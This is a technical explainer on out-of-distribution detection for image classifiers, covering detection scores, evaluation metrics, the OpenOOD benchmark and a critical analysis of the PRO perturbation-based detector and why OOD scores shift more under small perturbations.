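# Why out-of-distribution detection scores shift more than in-distribution scores when an image is slightly perturbed

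## Detection scores, small perturbations and how a score shift is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes that a machine-learning model learned. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to any image, even a photo of a house number, and often gives that label a high probability. A detector flags such images, usually by computing one number, the detection score, from the classifier's output and comparing it with a threshold. Images from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and images from another distribution, usually of classes that the classifier never learned, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

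Several studies report that a small change to the image shifts this score more, on average, for OOD images than for ID images. If so, a detector could use the shift as a second clue. But the shift may add no information beyond the original score, since OOD images already tend to get less confident predictions.

### From image to score

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes from airplane to truck, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns them into one number per class, the logits z₁ to z_C, where C is the number of classes. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

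pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A confident prediction might have one logit at 10 and nine at 2, which gives the top class a probability of 0.997 and each of the others about 0.0003. An unsure prediction might have one logit at 4, one at 3 and eight at 1, which gives probabilities of 0.566, 0.208 and 0.028 for each of the remaining eight. The logit margin, meaning the top logit minus the second-highest, is 8 in the first case and 1 in the second.

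The simplest detection score is the classifier's top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. The detector accepts an image as ID if its score is above the threshold. MSP is a poor direct measure of confidence. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP can still be used for detection if OOD images usually score lower than ID images.

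Temperature-scaled MSP divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, and a T above 1 flattens the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling as a simple way to correct probabilities that do not match a network's accuracy.

The entropy score is the negative Shannon entropy of all the class probabilities, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero for a fully certain prediction and −2.303 (minus the natural logarithm of 10) when ten classes are equally likely. For the unsure prediction, the top class contributes −0.322, the second −0.327 and the other eight together −0.805, for a total of −1.454. In practice, entropy and MSP rank images in much the same way. On CIFAR-10 models, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports detection results for the two scores that differ by at most about half a percentage point.

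*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) replaces the Shannon formula with a generalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the more strongly the score reacts to slight departures from certainty, but also the more sensitive it is to very small probabilities. With γ = 0.1, the confident prediction scores −4.60, and −4.04 of that comes from the nine classes with almost no probability. With a thousand classes, these small terms could outweigh the rest, so the sum includes only the M most probable classes.

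The energy score is computed directly from the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy (at T = 1) as −log Σ exp(zᵢ) and uses its negative as the score, so higher again means more likely ID. Unlike the softmax scores, the energy score rises when all logits rise together. The logarithm of MSP equals the top logit minus the energy score, so a rise shared by all logits cancels out of MSP. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

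| Score | Confident prediction | Unsure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.997 | 0.566 |
| MSP with T = 10 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| Entropy score | −0.027 | −1.454 |
| GEN (γ = 0.1, all ten classes) | −4.60 | −7.29 |
| Energy score | 10.00 | 4.57 |

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates the two kinds of image. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image; 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. They can disagree, as five ID and five OOD images under two invented scores show:

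| | ID images | OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 88% | 60% |
| Score B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 68% | 40% |

The ID image scores higher than the OOD image in 22 of the 25 possible pairs under score A, but in only 17 under score B. With five ID images, a threshold that accepts at least 95% has to accept all five, so it sits at the lowest ID score. Three OOD images score above it under A and two under B. Moving from A to B therefore improves FPR95 and worsens AUROC, because FPR95 depends on a threshold set by the lowest ID scores, while AUROC depends on all the pairs. The same happened with real data when Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 model and tested it against images of house numbers. FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%,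 while AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Results also depend on which OOD images the tester picks. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that fixes the choice. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), divides the test sets into near-OOD, which differ from the training data only in the classes they show, and far-OOD, which also look plainly different. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended it to these sets:

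| Classifier's training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken photographs of objects from 200 classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures surface patterns and Places365 scenes. ImageNet-1K is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. SSB-hard covers 980 other categories from a larger version of ImageNet, NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images, iNaturalist shows plants and animals, and OpenImage-O is drawn from the general Open Images collection. Zhang and colleagues removed images whose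 content overlapped with the CIFAR classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

For the CIFAR models, the OOD test sets are divided into near and far by image content. ImageNet's thousand classes already cover so much that Zhang and colleagues instead divided its OOD test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD images are therefore harder for an ImageNet model partly by construction. They are not always harder for CIFAR models either. On Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, MSP reached an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD images and only 77.76% on far-OOD images.

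OpenOOD also counts OOD images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. In the invented example, score A then gets 20% and score B 80%, so A now looks better than B. AUROC stays the same. The FPR95 figures in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) probably use this reversed definition, because the detector was tested on OpenOOD. Chen, Yeh and colleagues do not name the positive class, but their AUROCs for plain MSP on CIFAR-10 average to exactly the benchmark's 88.03% (near) and 90.73% (far), so they very likely used its evaluation code as well.

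### Perturbing an image

A perturbation is a list d of small changes, one for each pixel value. The perturbation budget ε caps the largest of them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) writes such a cap as ‖d‖ ≤ ε and notes that an attacker may target either the classifier or the detector. An attack on the classifier follows the gradient of the classification loss to try to change the label. An attack on the detector follows the gradient of the detection score and can succeed without changing the label.

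The crudest perturbation is Gaussian noise, which adds to every pixel value an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It has no strict budget, since about a third of the draws exceed σ in size. (Some benchmarks also use whole images of noise as OOD examples, which is a different thing.)

A signed-gradient step uses knowledge of the network. The gradient of the score g lists, for every pixel value, how steeply the score climbs as that value increases. The step keeps only the signs and moves every pixel value by the same amount:

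x′ = x − ε · sign(∇g(x))

If the step is small enough, the score falls with the minus sign and rises with a plus sign. Chen and colleagues perturb the image to lower the score, whereas Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, perturb it to raise the score.

A signed step changes the score far more than random noise of the same size. To a first approximation, the score change is the sum, over all pixel values, of the score's slope for that value times the change in the value. A signed step gives all 3,072 terms for a CIFAR image the same sign, while under random noise the signs are mixed and the terms mostly cancel. If all slopes were equally steep and σ equalled ε, the signed step would change the score by 3,072 units, and noise would typically change it by about 55 (√3,072). Results obtained with random noise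 therefore may not hold for chosen perturbations, and vice versa.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several signed steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves a pixel value more than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to the limit, which is called projection. Where the gradient changes along the way, PGD finds larger shifts than a single step of the same total length. Chen and colleagues' printed algorithm repeats the step without projection and keeps the lowest score found, including the original image's score. K steps of length ε can therefore change a pixel value by up to Kε.

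In each round, adversarial training uses such attacks to perturb the training images, within a budget, to raise the classification loss as far as possible. It then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Corruption-robust training aims instead for accuracy under noise, blur and similar damage.

### Converting units

An image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these by 255, and papers on attacks accordingly quote budgets such as 8/255, meaning eight grey levels. Many programs then normalise the result: they subtract the mean of the colour channel and divide by its standard deviation s. A step measured on the normalised numbers must be multiplied by s and by 255 to give grey levels:

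grey levels = 255 × s × normalised step

Chen and colleagues searched step lengths from 0.00005 to 0.01 on normalised images. They give no value for s, but for CIFAR-10 it is about 0.25 in each channel. A step of 0.001 is then 0.06 of a grey level, and the longest step, 0.01, is 0.64 of a level. Seven steps of 0.01, the most they allowed, could add up to about 4.5 levels. By comparison, a perturbation of 8/255 is 0.125 on the normalised scale, over a hundred times a step of 0.001. Rounding would erase most of these steps if the image were saved as an ordinary file. They suit a detector that probes the network from inside, but are not much use for judging what an attacker could do if they had to submit an image file.

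### The claim and three meanings of "fragile"

For one image x, the largest score shift within the budget is

Δ(x) = max |g(x) − g(x + d)|, over all d with no pixel change above ε.

As Chen and colleagues state it, the claim is that the expected value of Δ(x) is greater when x comes from the OOD distribution than when it comes from the ID distribution. Because this compares averages, a minority of OOD images with very large shifts could make it true even if the typical OOD image shifted no more than the typical ID image. The claim also applies to only one score and one perturbation budget at a time. With ten classes, MSP can shift by at most 0.9, while the energy score has no such bound, so the sizes of their shifts are not comparable. No one can compute the maximum shift exactly for a large network. PGD gives a lower bound on it, and a handful of random draws usually gives a much looser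 one.

The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the shift. Suppose an ID image has an MSP of 0.97, and perturbations within the budget can move it anywhere between 0.87 and 0.99. An OOD image has an MSP of 0.60, which can move anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85. The ID score can fall by up to 0.10 and the OOD score by up to 0.05, so the ID image is more fragile if fragility is measured by the largest fall. The OOD image is more fragile if it is measured by the largest rise (0.25 against 0.02) or the largest absolute shift (0.25 against 0.10).

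The inequality holds for this pair, but lowering both scores as far as possible would narrow the gap between them from 0.37 to 0.32. Chen and colleagues motivate their detector by saying that OOD confidence is more prone to reduction, but their inequality is about absolute shifts, which can be upward or downward. The OOD shifts must therefore be mostly downward for evidence of the inequality to support a detector that lowers scores.

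## One gradient step on CIFAR-10: the PRO measurements

Chen and colleagues based their detector, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), on the idea that a small perturbation lowers the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. To support this, they plotted how far scores moved after a single gradient step and mapped the score around eight images. They then tested the detector on several classifiers.

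The simplest case is OpenOOD's default CIFAR-10 classifier, which had no robust training. It is a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs with the usual cross-entropy loss, and it classifies 95.06% of ID test images correctly. They ran the training three times, and Chen and colleagues average their results for this model over three checkpoints (saved copies of the trained network).

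### Score shifts after one step

For each image, Chen and colleagues took one signed-gradient step that should lower the MSP. They subtracted the original MSP from the new one, so a negative shift means confidence fell. They did this with several step lengths and plotted the distribution of the shifts for ID and OOD images. At a given step length, every image gets an equally large perturbation, so differences in the shift come from how the score responds to it.

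The plot in the main paper comes from a model with robust training, but in the supplement Chen and colleagues repeat the measurement on a CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training. They conclude that OOD scores are generally more susceptible there too, and they attribute this to ordinary training, which they think already smooths the score around ID images. It is not entirely clear which model the second plot shows. The text says it had no adversarial training, but the caption also calls it "robust", so it may not be the default ResNet-18.

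Chen and colleagues published these measurements only as plots, without the mean, median or spread of the shifts. Their claim is about the average largest absolute shift in each group, which readers cannot get from a plot of signed shifts after one step. One step also tests only one perturbation within the budget, so it can miss a larger shift, and the size of the shortfall may differ between ID and OOD images. A table of mean absolute shifts for each step length, with margins of error, would have tested the claim more directly.

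The plots show whether scores rose or fell. Chen and colleagues report that many OOD scores rose under a large step, even though the step was meant to lower them. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, so a long step can pass the lowest point and go up the other side.

With MSP, this can happen when a different class becomes the top class. Suppose there are two classes, so that MSP equals 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the logit margin. A low-confidence prediction with a margin of 0.4 has an MSP of 0.60. A small step that reduces the margin by 0.3 lowers the MSP to 0.52. A large step that reduces it by 1.4 makes the other class the top one, with a margin of 1.0, and the MSP rises to 0.73. The same large step would lower the MSP of a high-confidence prediction with a margin of 4 from 0.98 to 0.93. Overshooting is therefore more likely for low-confidence predictions, which are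 more common among OOD images. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

The claim is about how much a score changes, whether it rises or falls, so large steps could make OOD images look both more fragile and more like ID images.

### Score landscapes of eight images

Chen and colleagues also drew contour maps of the score around single images. They picked two random directions d₁ and d₂ in the space of pixel values and plotted

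z(α, β) = g(x + αd₁ + βd₂)

where α and β set how far the image moves in each direction. The original image sits at α = β = 0. They drew maps for four CIFAR-10 images and for one image each from SVHN, Textures, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The MSP maps are smoother around the CIFAR-10 images. The energy score varies more than MSP, although its unbounded scale makes that comparison hard to interpret.

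The maps illustrate the effect but give little evidence of how common it is, because Chen and colleagues selected the four ID and four OOD images and do not say how. A random sample of that size could be informative. If the groups did not differ, all four ID images would be flatter than all four OOD images in only 1 of 70 draws.

The maps also use random directions, whereas the detector follows the gradient. Chen and colleagues note that the landscape would be much sharper along the gradient. An image's score could therefore look flat on such a map and still fall quickly under a perturbation that follows the gradient.

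### The detector, step by step

PRO replaces an existing detection score with the lowest score that it finds near the image:

1. Compute the score of the original image and record it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by ε in the direction that should lower the score.
3. Compute the score of the changed image and record it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the image has moved K times.
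5. Take the lowest of the K + 1 recorded scores and compare it with the threshold.

Suppose K is 3 and an OOD image scores 0.62 at first, then 0.55, 0.49 and 0.53. PRO returns the lowest score, 0.49. If an ID image scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, PRO returns 0.96. The gap between the two images' scores grows from 0.36 to 0.47.

Taking the lowest score protects the detector against overshooting, because the original score is one of those recorded and the new score can never be higher. Chen and colleagues describe a best case in which ID scores stay the same and OOD scores fall. Every ID image that already scored above an OOD image would still do so, and the detector could only improve. If ID scores also fall, the result depends on which scores fall further.

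PRO needs the network's gradients, but not retraining or access to the training images. With K = 3, it runs the network forward four times and backward three times for each image, while plain MSP runs it forward once. Chen and colleagues capped K at 7 to limit computation.

They applied PRO to four scores: MSP, MSP with temperature scaling, the entropy score and GEN. In each case the steps follow the gradient of the score in question. The supplement lists these example settings for CIFAR-10, here with the largest total change to a pixel value, assuming a channel standard deviation of 0.25:

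| Score | Step length on normalised images | Steps (K) | Largest total change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.06 |
| MSP with T = 1000 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Entropy score | 0.001 | 1 | 0.06 |
| GEN (γ = 0.1, M = 10) | 0.001 | 5 | 0.32 |

For MSP, the total perturbation is about 140 times smaller than the common attack budget of 8/255. Even if the standard deviation were 0.5, the maximum possible for pixel values between 0 and 1, the total would stay below 0.12 of a grey level.

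Such small changes can still move the score because their effects add up. To a first approximation, K steps change it as follows:

new score ≈ g(x) − Kε · Σᵢ |∂g/∂xᵢ|

The sum runs over all 3,072 pixel values. With the MSP settings, Kε is 0.0009, so the MSP falls by 0.1 only if the slope averages about 0.036 per pixel value. At that slope, changing one pixel value by a standard deviation, about 64 grey levels, would change the MSP by about 0.036 if the slope stayed constant. At these settings, PRO roughly subtracts a penalty for local steepness from the original score. The good results are therefore weak evidence of how scores behave under perturbations large enough to see.

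At a temperature of T = 1,000, MSP is approximately (1/C) · (1 + (top logit − mean logit)/T). The score then ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the mean logit, and it no longer levels off near 1 for confident predictions. PRO with this setting is therefore more like a logit-based detector than plain MSP.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) criticises both PRO and ODIN, the score-raising detector by Liang and colleagues, for relying on one direction, since an attacker can push the score the other way.

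### Results on the default model

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, in percent, for the default ResNet-18 with and without PRO:

| OOD test set | MSP | MSP with PRO | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 53.08 / 87.19 | 38.22 / 88.18 | 58.75 / 87.21 | 37.38 / 89.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 43.27 / 88.87 | 32.20 / 90.03 | 48.59 / 89.20 | 30.37 / 91.90 |
| MNIST (far) | 23.64 / 92.63 | 28.73 / 91.00 | 23.00 / 93.83 | 24.07 / 92.91 |
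| SVHN (far) | 25.82 / 91.46 | 22.34 / 92.35 | 28.14 / 91.97 | 19.23 / 94.44 |
| Textures (far) | 34.96 / 89.89 | 32.85 / 89.09 | 40.74 / 90.14 | 34.91 / 90.27 |
| Places365 (far) | 42.47 / 88.92 | 33.94 / 89.72 | 47.03 / 89.46 | 31.65 / 91.72 |
| Average of six | 37.21 / 89.83 | 31.38 / 90.06 | 41.04 / 90.30 | 29.60 / 91.79 |

PRO helps most on near-OOD images. Averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it lowers the FPR95 of MSP by 13.0 points and that of GEN by 19.8 points. Their AUROC rises by 1.1 and 2.5 points, respectively. On the four far-OOD sets, PRO lowers the FPR95 of MSP by only 2.3 points on average, and MSP's AUROC falls by 0.2 points.

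AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the images' scores, so these gains mean that PRO changes that order. If an image's final score depended only on its original score and always increased with it, both measures would stay the same. So the size of the fall in score must sometimes differ between images that started with similar scores, and on near-OOD data these differences mostly improve detection.

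PRO makes detection worse on MNIST. It raises the FPR95 of MSP from 23.64% to 28.73% and lowers its AUROC by 1.6 points. With GEN, both measures worsen by about one point. These results show that the best case, in which ID scores stay fixed, does not hold for this model. Because PRO never raises an OOD score, AUROC can get worse only if some ID scores fall too. On MNIST, enough of them fell below the scores of digit images to outweigh the improvements elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do not explain why MNIST behaves differently from SVHN, which also shows digits.

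The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. PRO improves GEN's average FPR95 by 11.4 points, but part of that only closes the gap between unperturbed GEN and unperturbed MSP, which has a lower FPR95. Compared with unperturbed MSP, GEN with PRO gains 7.6 points. The entropy version reaches 30.68/91.11 and the temperature-scaled version 31.86/91.48, but the results table for this model has no unperturbed entropy or temperature-scaled scores for comparison. Zhang and colleagues report temperature-scaled AUROCs that average 90.01% over the same six sets, though not necessarily at T = 1000, so some of the difference from 91.48% may come from the temperature.

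Random variation between training runs could explain the smallest gains. Over Zhang and colleagues' three runs, the AUROC of MSP had a standard deviation of 0.25 points on near-OOD images and 0.43 on far-OOD images. PRO's average AUROC gain over MSP, 0.23 points, is smaller than either standard deviation, but its near-OOD gain of 1.1 points is well above both. If both scores come from the same checkpoints, some of the variation cancels when they are compared, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much the differences vary between runs.

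On this model, KNN (k-nearest neighbours) has better averages than all four PRO versions on both measures, at 27.52/92.19. It compares the network's internal features for an image with its features for the training images, and flags the image if the closest matches are far away. Most of its FPR95 lead over GEN with PRO comes from Textures, where KNN scores 24.06% and GEN with PRO scores 34.91%.

For the default model, GEN with PRO and KNN are nearly tied on near-OOD images, although Chen and colleagues say that PRO performs best here too. On CIFAR-100, KNN has an FPR95 of 37.64 and an AUROC of 89.73, compared with 37.38 and 89.50 for GEN with PRO. On Tiny ImageNet, their FPR95 is the same and PRO's AUROC is 0.34 points higher. Unlike KNN, PRO doesn't need the training images.

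### Why FPR95 improves far more than AUROC

On CIFAR-100 images, PRO improves the FPR95 of MSP by 14.9 points but its AUROC by only 1.0 point. The two measures weight high-scoring OOD images very differently.

The FPR95 figures very likely follow OpenOOD's reversed definition, which sets the threshold so that only the top 5% of OOD images score above it. Under this definition, FPR95 is the share of ID images that score below the OOD image at the 95th percentile of OOD scores. The average share of ID images that score below an OOD image, taken over all OOD images, is 100% minus AUROC.

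| MSP on CIFAR-100 images | Without PRO | With PRO |
|---|---|---|
| ID images below the OOD image at the 95th percentile | 53.08% | 38.22% |
| ID images below an OOD image, on average | 12.81% | 11.82% |

Without PRO, the threshold lies above the median ID score. A classifier with 95% accuracy gives most ID images an MSP very close to 1, so their scores are tightly packed, and a small drop in the threshold relative to them moves many ID images to the correct side. PRO helps most with the OOD images that the classifier labels with unwarranted near-certainty.

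The small AUROC gain shows that the improvement is narrow. If each OOD image in the top tenth had improved by 14.9 points, those images alone would have raised AUROC by about 1.5 points. It rose by 1.0, so either fewer images improved that much or others got worse. On Textures, some clearly got worse, since the FPR95 of MSP improved by 2.1 points while its AUROC fell by 0.8. PRO lowered the scores of the high-scoring texture images but worsened the ranking of ID and OOD images with lower scores.

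The reversed definition also limits the large FPR95 gains to thresholds that catch 95% of OOD images. At such a threshold, PRO rejects fewer ID images by mistake. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would be far lower, among the scores of the least confident ID predictions, and the published FPR95 figures do not measure whether PRO helps there.

### Choosing the step length and the number of steps

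PRO has two settings, ε and K, that plain MSP does not have. Chen and colleagues chose them on the benchmark's validation images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for validation. The benchmark's search selects the settings with the highest AUROC on these images, so the large gains in FPR95 do not come from tuning for FPR95.

The test set contains none of the validation images and no images from their 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. This is stricter than in earlier work, where researchers often tuned detectors on the test images. But the OOD validation images come from the same source as one of the two near-OOD test sets. The search therefore favours settings that separate CIFAR-10 from other small photographs of objects, and it uses no handwritten digits. That could partly explain why detection improves on near-OOD images but worsens on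 MNIST. Repeating the search with digits or textures as the OOD validation images would show how much of this difference comes from the choice of validation images.

The results do not seem to depend on one particular choice of settings. Chen and colleagues varied the step size and K for PRO with MSP on three default CIFAR-10 models from independent training runs, and found that with small steps, detection improved steadily as K increased. They therefore recommend small steps, which also fits their finding that large steps often raise OOD scores. However, they warn that the best settings may vary between trained models. Anyone applying PRO to a new classifier would have to repeat the search, which requires some OOD images similar to those they expect to encounter.

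## Why out-of-distribution scores move more

A perturbation changes the logits, and the softmax turns that change into a change in the score. An OOD score can therefore move further than an ID score because its logits change more, or because the same logit change has a larger effect on the score. Three explanations build on this:

| Explanation | Why OOD scores would move more | What it predicts |
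|---|---|---|
| Softmax slope | OOD predictions are less confident, and the softmax responds more strongly there | MSP shifts differ between ID and OOD images, but shifts in the logit margin need not |
| Boundary distance | OOD images lie closer to a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit | More OOD images change their predicted class within a given budget |
| Training coverage | Training makes the network insensitive to small changes only near the training images | Logits move further for OOD images, even at equal clean scores |

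These explanations can all hold at once. The most important question for a detector is whether the softmax slope alone explains the difference. If it does, perturbing the image provides no information beyond the original score.

### The slope of the softmax

With two classes, MSP is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the logit margin. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

dp/dm = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when the classes tie, 0.09 at an MSP of 0.9 and about 0.01 at an MSP of 0.99. For the entropy score, the slope is m · p(1 − p), because its derivative with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)), which equals m. The table shows what happens when a perturbation lowers the margin by 1:

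| Margin | MSP | Fall in MSP | Entropy score | Fall in entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 5 | 0.9975 → 0.9933 | 0.004 | −0.017 → −0.040 | 0.023 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.8808 → 0.7311 | 0.150 | −0.365 → −0.582 | 0.217 |

For the same logit change, MSP falls about 35 times as much for the less confident prediction. The ratio is about 9.5 for the entropy score because the extra factor m partly offsets the flattening. The entropy score is steepest at a margin of about 1.5 and flat at a tie, where MSP is steepest. The choice of score therefore affects which images look most fragile.

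With more than two classes, the gradient of the MSP, p, is p(1 − p) times a weighted average of the gradients of the gaps between the top logit and each other logit. Each gap is weighted by the other class's share of the remaining probability. Of the two ten-class predictions introduced at the start, the one with an MSP of 0.997 has a p(1 − p) of 0.003, and the one with an MSP of 0.566 has 0.246. If the gaps were equally sensitive to the pixel values in both, the MSP of the less certain prediction would move about 80 times as far.

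Real ID and OOD images differ less than these examples do, but still enough to matter. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a CIFAR-10 model and measured an average MSP of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and 0.800 on house numbers. These averages limit the mean of p(1 − p) to at most 0.048 on the ID images and 0.180 on CIFAR-100. The true means are lower by the variance of MSP in each group, so their ratio is uncertain. Even if the logits moved the same way for both groups, the softmax slope could plausibly make OOD shifts several times larger.

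MSP also cannot exceed 1, so an ID image at 0.949 can rise by at most 0.051, while a CIFAR-100 image at 0.764 can rise by up to 0.236. This difference affects the fragility measure, which counts rises as well as falls.

The energy score has neither the ceiling nor the factor p(1 − p). Its gradient is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, and does not shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. That may be why the energy score varied more than MSP in the contour maps by Chen and colleagues. They suggested a different explanation, that the logits have a subtler connection to the cross-entropy loss.

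The scale of the logits also affects the comparison. Suppose a two-class network gives one image a margin of 6 and another a margin of 1, and a tiny perturbation lowers both margins equally. The second image's MSP falls about 80 times as far. Doubling every logit raises this ratio to about 17,000 without changing the predicted classes or the order of the scores. A large difference in average MSP shift can therefore result from large logits alone.

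### Why equal logit changes do not help a detector

Suppose a perturbation reduces the gap between the top logit and every other logit by the same amount c, for every image. The odds p/(1 − p) then shrink by the same factor for all images:

new p/(1 − p) = exp(−c) × old p/(1 − p)

As long as the top class stays on top, an image with a higher MSP before the perturbation also has a higher MSP afterwards. The new score is an increasing function of the old one, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change. This holds for any number of classes. The following two-class example has three ID and three OOD images, and every margin falls by 1:

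| Image | Margin | MSP | Fall in MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 6 → 5 | 0.998 → 0.993 | 0.004 |
| ID 2 | 5 → 4 | 0.993 → 0.982 | 0.011 |
| ID 3 | 3 → 2 | 0.953 → 0.881 | 0.072 |
| OOD 1 | 4 → 3 | 0.982 → 0.953 | 0.029 |
| OOD 2 | 2 → 1 | 0.881 → 0.731 | 0.150 |
| OOD 3 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.818 → 0.622 | 0.195 |

The OOD scores fall by 0.125 on average, more than four times the average fall of 0.029 for the ID scores. This doubles the gap between the two average scores, from 0.088 to 0.183. The ID image still has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, as it did before the perturbation, and AUROC stays at 89%. No threshold would sort the images any better than before, even though a histogram of the scores would seem to show better separation.

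A perturbation improves the detector only if it moves OOD and ID logits by different amounts. An OOD image may wrongly score above an ID image because its margin is 0.5 higher. The perturbation corrects their order only if it lowers the OOD image's margin by over 0.5 more than the ID image's. Small perturbations can therefore reorder only images whose clean scores were close. They help if, among such images, the OOD logits tend to move further.

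The argument fails for images with a margin smaller than c, because another class then overtakes the top class and MSP starts to rise again.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reach a similar conclusion for detecting misclassified images. They prove that a perturbation can change the predicted class only if the clean margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The factor √2 comes from the smallest logit change that closes the margin, in which the top logit falls by half the margin and the runner-up rises by half. Since the clean output already contains the margin, stability can add information only if the logit change differs between correct and incorrect predictions with the same clean output. In their tests on clean images, the logit change barely differed between such predictions.

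When an in-distribution image and an OOD image have the same MSP, the factor p(1 − p) is also the same, so any difference in how fast their MSP falls must come from the logits. PRO's AUROC gains on near-OOD data suggest that such a difference exists, at least on the default CIFAR-10 model.

### Distance to the decision boundary

How large a perturbation must be to change the predicted class depends on the margin and on how quickly the margin shrinks. If the margin has gradient ∇m and the perturbation may change each pixel value by up to ε, then to a first approximation the class changes when

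ε ≈ m / Σᵢ |∂m/∂xᵢ|

Suppose two images both have a margin of 3. If the best perturbation lowers the first image's margin by 0.5 per grey level, that image is about six grey levels from the boundary. If the best perturbation lowers the second image's margin by 3 per grey level, that image is about one grey level away. The two images can have the same clean score, and only a perturbation or a gradient would reveal the difference. An image may also be close to the boundary because its margin is small, and its clean score usually shows this.

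The best-known evidence that OOD images lie closer to boundaries does not measure distance in pixels. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023), the distance is between the image's features, meaning the numbers that enter the network's last layer, and the point where the prediction changes. The last layer is linear: each class has a weight vector w, and its logit is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The distance to the boundary between the predicted class a and another class c is therefore estimated as

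distance = (zₐ − z_c) / ‖wₐ − w_c‖

The result is exact for the nearest boundary and a lower bound for the others, because the model may predict a third class before it predicts class c. The relative error was below 1.5% compared with slow iterative optimisation.

The numerator is the gap between two logits, and the denominator depends only on the pair of classes. If all the weight vectors were equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary would be the logit margin divided by a constant. Feature distance and clean confidence are therefore closely related.

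Liu and Qin found that CIFAR-10 features tend to lie farther from the boundaries than OOD features, including those of house numbers. For CIFAR-10 they show this in plots, but for an ImageNet ResNet-50 they also report the AUROC of the average distance to all boundaries:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.74 | 80.63 | 79.76 | 79.61 | 81.94 |
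| Energy score | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| Average boundary distance | 90.51 | 85.55 | 83.05 | 86.79 | 86.48 |
| Boundary distance divided by distance from the training mean | 93.67 | 86.97 | 84.27 | 92.12 | 89.26 |

SUN is another collection of scene photographs. Liu and Qin took the MSP and energy score results from earlier work, so small differences may come from the trained network. On average, boundary distance does about as well as the energy score, which is also computed from the clean logits.

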